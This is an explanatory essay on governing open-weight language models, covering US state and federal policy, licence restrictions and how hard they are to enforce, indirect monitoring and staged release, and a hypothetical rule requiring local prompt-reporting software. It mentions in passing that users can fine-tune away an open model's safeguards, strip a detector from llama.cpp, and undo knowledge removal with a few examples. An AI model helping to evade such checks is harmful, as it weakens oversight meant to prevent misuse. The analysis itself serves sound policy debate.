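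New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer handles reports properly, but not what people do with its models on their own machines.

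### US policy since the NTIA report

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. The government would gather evidence about the models' capabilities and risks, decide what evidence would justify action, and act if it found such evidence. The plan did not involve inspecting people's computers.

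The NTIA wrote the report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the US had voluntary guidance but no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that month, encouraged open releases.

Government bodies have continued some of the work that the NTIA recommended. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published an evaluation of the abilities, security and adoption of DeepSeek's models. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use. Both publications covered models and methods rather than individual users, which fits the NTIA's idea of monitoring. The state laws on incidents have since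 added duties for the largest developers, but the federal government still does not require people to register downloaded models.

### Licence terms and the difficulty of checking them

A developer can use a licence to impose conditions that the law does not. Some licences ban particular uses, such as making malware or giving medical advice without professional oversight. Some conditions apply only to large businesses. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company needed separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The licence for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

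These size conditions affect only large businesses, which are easy to identify and usually know how many users they have. According to the European Commission, a user threshold disqualifies the developer's licence from the open-source exemption, but proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights may be acceptable.

#### How many models have rules on use

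In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% had a licence that restricted how the model could be used, while 61.5% had an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be over a million. On that basis, about 79,000 models, fewer than 5% of the total, had licences that restricted use.

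The researchers also ran a website that helps people write such licences, and visitors created 308 in 14 months. Every licence had to contain the same ten clauses, including a ban on use for weaponry or warfare, so the presence of these clauses is little evidence of what developers most want to prevent. The most popular of the 15 optional clauses, which bans deliberately misleading others, appeared in only a quarter of the licences.

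Checking whether anyone obeys the rules is much harder than counting them. A scan of public code can show that a health app uses a certain model, but not whether a doctor reviews the app's advice. McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for checking compliance are severely lacking, especially for universities and small organisations. They suggest a public channel for complaints and say fingerprints and watermarks might help. These measures would work best on public products, since a private user who breaks a licence usually leaves nothing for a complainant to see.

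Supporters of free software object to such restrictions because they believe people should be able to run software for any purpose. Some developers have changed their minds about the restrictions. For example, DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people can use the model for.

#### Model cards and conflicting terms

Most developers describe a model's purpose and limitations in a document called a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. Many safety sections gave general warnings without describing any tests, so users could not use them to judge when the safeguards were likely to fail.

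A use policy can also conflict with the licence. Alibaba publishes a use policy for Qwen, but the model cards do not mention it, and most Qwen models are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which already grants broad permission to use them. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could reach through a link but never clearly accepted. Copyright also may not protect weights at all, because it normally requires a human author, and in that case a licence based on copyright would have little force.

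Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached, and a safety card that lists a model's ancestors and any models whose output helped to train it. They also suggest cryptographically signing the cards and using software that passes this information on to derivatives. These measures could make the family trees on model hubs more complete if uploaders cooperate. They acknowledge, however, that developers of open models often have no practical way to detect violations. *Beyond the Binary* describes an apparent failure of licence terms, in which people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use.

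### Monitoring open models indirectly

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for managing the risks of open models. Tse and colleagues recommend three ways to learn about misuse when a developer cannot observe it:

- study abuse of similar hosted models, and assume that some people do the same with downloaded ones;
- monitor derivatives that people have uploaded to public websites;
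- share warnings and incident reports with other organisations.

If a hosting company notices many customers asking its model for a new kind of malware, it could warn the developers of open models, who could test whether their own models can write it. This might give security companies time to prepare without identifying any private user. The method assumes that people misuse hosted and local models in similar ways, which is least likely for people who chose a local model to avoid a host's logs.

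Since these methods reveal only some types of misuse, the framework puts more weight on the decision to release a model. It divides models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models openly, should restrict access to yellow-zone models or open it in stages, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. A dangerous ability calls for more caution in an open model than in a hosted one, because users can remove the open model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend testing the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make by fine-tuning, as well as the version the developer plans to publish.

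Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release. Because the model could be misused, Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate it in a controlled setting. It then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

This is a developer's account of its own release, and the framework includes neither the test results nor the conditions that would have stopped publication. Epoch AI reported that the model could still turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Staged release can give defenders a head start, but only until the model is published.

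### The case for monitoring private use

Suppose a government required every program that runs a language model to check prompts on the user's computer and report suspicious ones to the police. This rule is invented, but it makes clear what a supporter of monitoring would have to show:

1. People can do serious harm with models on private computers.
2. Running a model locally hides this from people who could otherwise prevent it.
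3. Monitoring would reveal enough of the misuse to prevent much of the harm.
4. The benefit would justify the intrusion.

The first two premises are true of some kinds of misuse. The reporting rule has much more trouble with the other two.

#### How much harm local models add

People already use altered local models to make child sexual abuse images and political disinformation. Future models might also help people of average expertise create new pathogens or carry out cyberattacks. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not occurred, but warned that waiting for clear evidence of it could be a serious mistake.

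Critics reply that only the harm added by local models matters. Suppose fraudsters use local models in 1,000 scams a year, but would have carried out 900 of them anyway, using a hosted model or writing the messages themselves. Even perfect monitoring of local models would prevent only about 100 scams a year. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

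The objection is strong for fraudulent emails, which people wrote long before language models existed, but weaker for synthetic abuse images, because offenders rely heavily on altered open models to make them. Small increases in risk can also add up. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, every release may look acceptable while the total risk grows a great deal. They can avoid this by also comparing new models with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2022.

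#### What local use hides

Running a model locally hides the prompts, but a crime committed with its help often leaves evidence elsewhere. A fraudster, for example, has to send emails and collect money, so email providers, banks and victims may notice something. Police can investigate this evidence without knowing that the fraudster used a model.

The second premise is more convincing when the harm stays private or when preparation is the main concern. Someone who generates abuse images and never shares them may leave no trace outside the computer, and someone who plans a biological attack may go unnoticed until it is too late. These cases are the best argument for watching private machines, but they are presumably a tiny share of all use, which makes them hard to find by watching everyone.

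#### What the reporting rule would catch

Suppose 10 million people run models at home and 1,000 of them use the models for serious crimes. A detector identifies 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users:

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 criminals flagged

9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 innocent people flagged

Only about 8% of the people reported to the police would be criminals, even if the criminals left the detector switched on. If nine in ten of them used a program without it, the police would still receive about 10,000 false reports but only 90 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of the people reported would be criminals.

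The detector would be easy to avoid. The code of llama.cpp is public, so anyone able to edit it could remove the check and share the modified version. People could also keep an old version or disconnect their computers from the internet. The detector would therefore mostly monitor people who had no reason to avoid it.

Default settings would probably catch some careless criminals, such as CopyCop's operators, who left their instructions to a model in published articles. But the police would still have to deal with the false reports, and a prompt is often poor evidence of what somebody intends. A security researcher and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw, and a novelist may ask how a poison works. Even hosting companies, which have account records and earlier conversations, make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, has banned accounts and later reversed the bans.

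#### Privacy and proportionality

People may tell a local model things they would not tell another person, and may give it medical notes, legal papers or diaries. Searching everyone's prompts would expose far more than counting installed programs. It would also take away privacy, which is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

European courts usually ask whether an intrusion has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it and goes no further than necessary. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecom companies to store records of everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The reporting rule would cover what people said as well, so it would be even harder to justify. The court has since allowed general retention of such records for a limited time when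 a country faces a serious threat to national security, so a ruling on the reporting rule could depend on how serious and immediate the threat was.

Supporters could point out that the check would run on the user's own computer, so most prompts would never leave it. That would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. In August 2021, Apple announced a similar plan to compare photos on people's phones with known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 after criticism from privacy and security experts. Apple's system would have looked only for matches with known images, while a prompt detector would have to judge new text, which leaves more room for error.

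#### Political freedom

A government could also use the reporting software against its critics. The list of reported topics might start with subjects such as explosives and malware, but a later update could add protests or banned books. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services already require providers to control content. In a country with such rules, a local model may be one of the few ways to draft a political article without a company or the government reading it.

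A legislature could try to prevent this by fixing the list of topics in law, letting independent experts inspect the software and requiring a judge to approve any further investigation. These safeguards are valuable where courts are independent, but much weaker where the same government controls both the courts and the list. Such a government would not have to build the monitoring system itself if software makers had already built one for other countries. People might also avoid asking lawful questions because they could not be sure what the software would report.

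#### "Right to compute" laws

Some US politicians want to protect private computing by law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, was the first such state law. Under the Act, government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The Act's examples of such interests include dealing with fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

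If Montana banned software that lacked a prompt detector, it would be restricting what people can run, so the state would have to meet this demanding test. It would have difficulty showing that the ban was necessary, because people could easily avoid the detector. A voluntary survey should raise no problem, because it would restrict nobody. It is less clear how the Act would apply to secret monitoring, which might invade people's privacy without restricting how they use their computers.

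The Act applies only to government action, so it does not stop a software company from collecting telemetry. As a state law, it cannot override a valid federal law. It also protects only lawful uses, so it does not cover crimes committed with a private model.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

Governments have options between watching everyone and doing nothing. These need much less information about individuals than watching everyone would, but each deals with only part of the problem.

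| Approach | Information about individuals | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring everyone's prompts | The content of private conversations | Catch some careless offenders | False reports and easy evasion |
| Measuring total use | Little or none after aggregation | Show how common different uses are | Does not stop a particular crime |
| Checks before release | None | Keep some dangerous abilities out of new models | Does not affect copies that people already have |
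| Stronger defences | Usually none | Reduce harm from any model or method | Slow and sometimes expensive |

#### Measuring total use

Surveys and randomised reports from phones could show how many people run models and, if respondents answer honestly, roughly what they use them for. These figures would help settle the argument over added harm. For example, if a survey found that almost nobody used local models for medical advice, new rules on that use could wait. But aggregate data describe ordinary use better than rare misuse, which few people would admit to.

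#### Checks before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable safeguards. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to remove the knowledge after training, and they performed as well on unrelated tasks. In some cases, fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples undid such a removal.

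Filtering also has limits, because a user can give the model a document containing the missing information, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. There is also no shared standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely release a model that another would hold back. They propose making a model's degree of openness depend on evidence that it is safe, but this would require agreement among developers in many countries.

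#### Stronger defences

Defences can work even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the design from a local model, a hosted one or a textbook. Faster software updates would leave attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. Open models can help with this work, because security teams can run them on their own machines and adapt them.

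These measures also protect against copies that are already on private disks, which checks before release cannot do. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to release today might be acceptable after defences improve. The difficulty is that models may improve faster than defences, which would make new releases less acceptable over time.

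None of this would stop someone from making abuse images in private. For such cases, police can investigate a suspect and ask a court for a warrant to search the suspect's computer. This is far easier to justify than searching everyone's computer, because police already have evidence against the suspect and a judge can limit what they examine. It will miss offenders who never attract suspicion, but many of them would also have avoided the reporting software.
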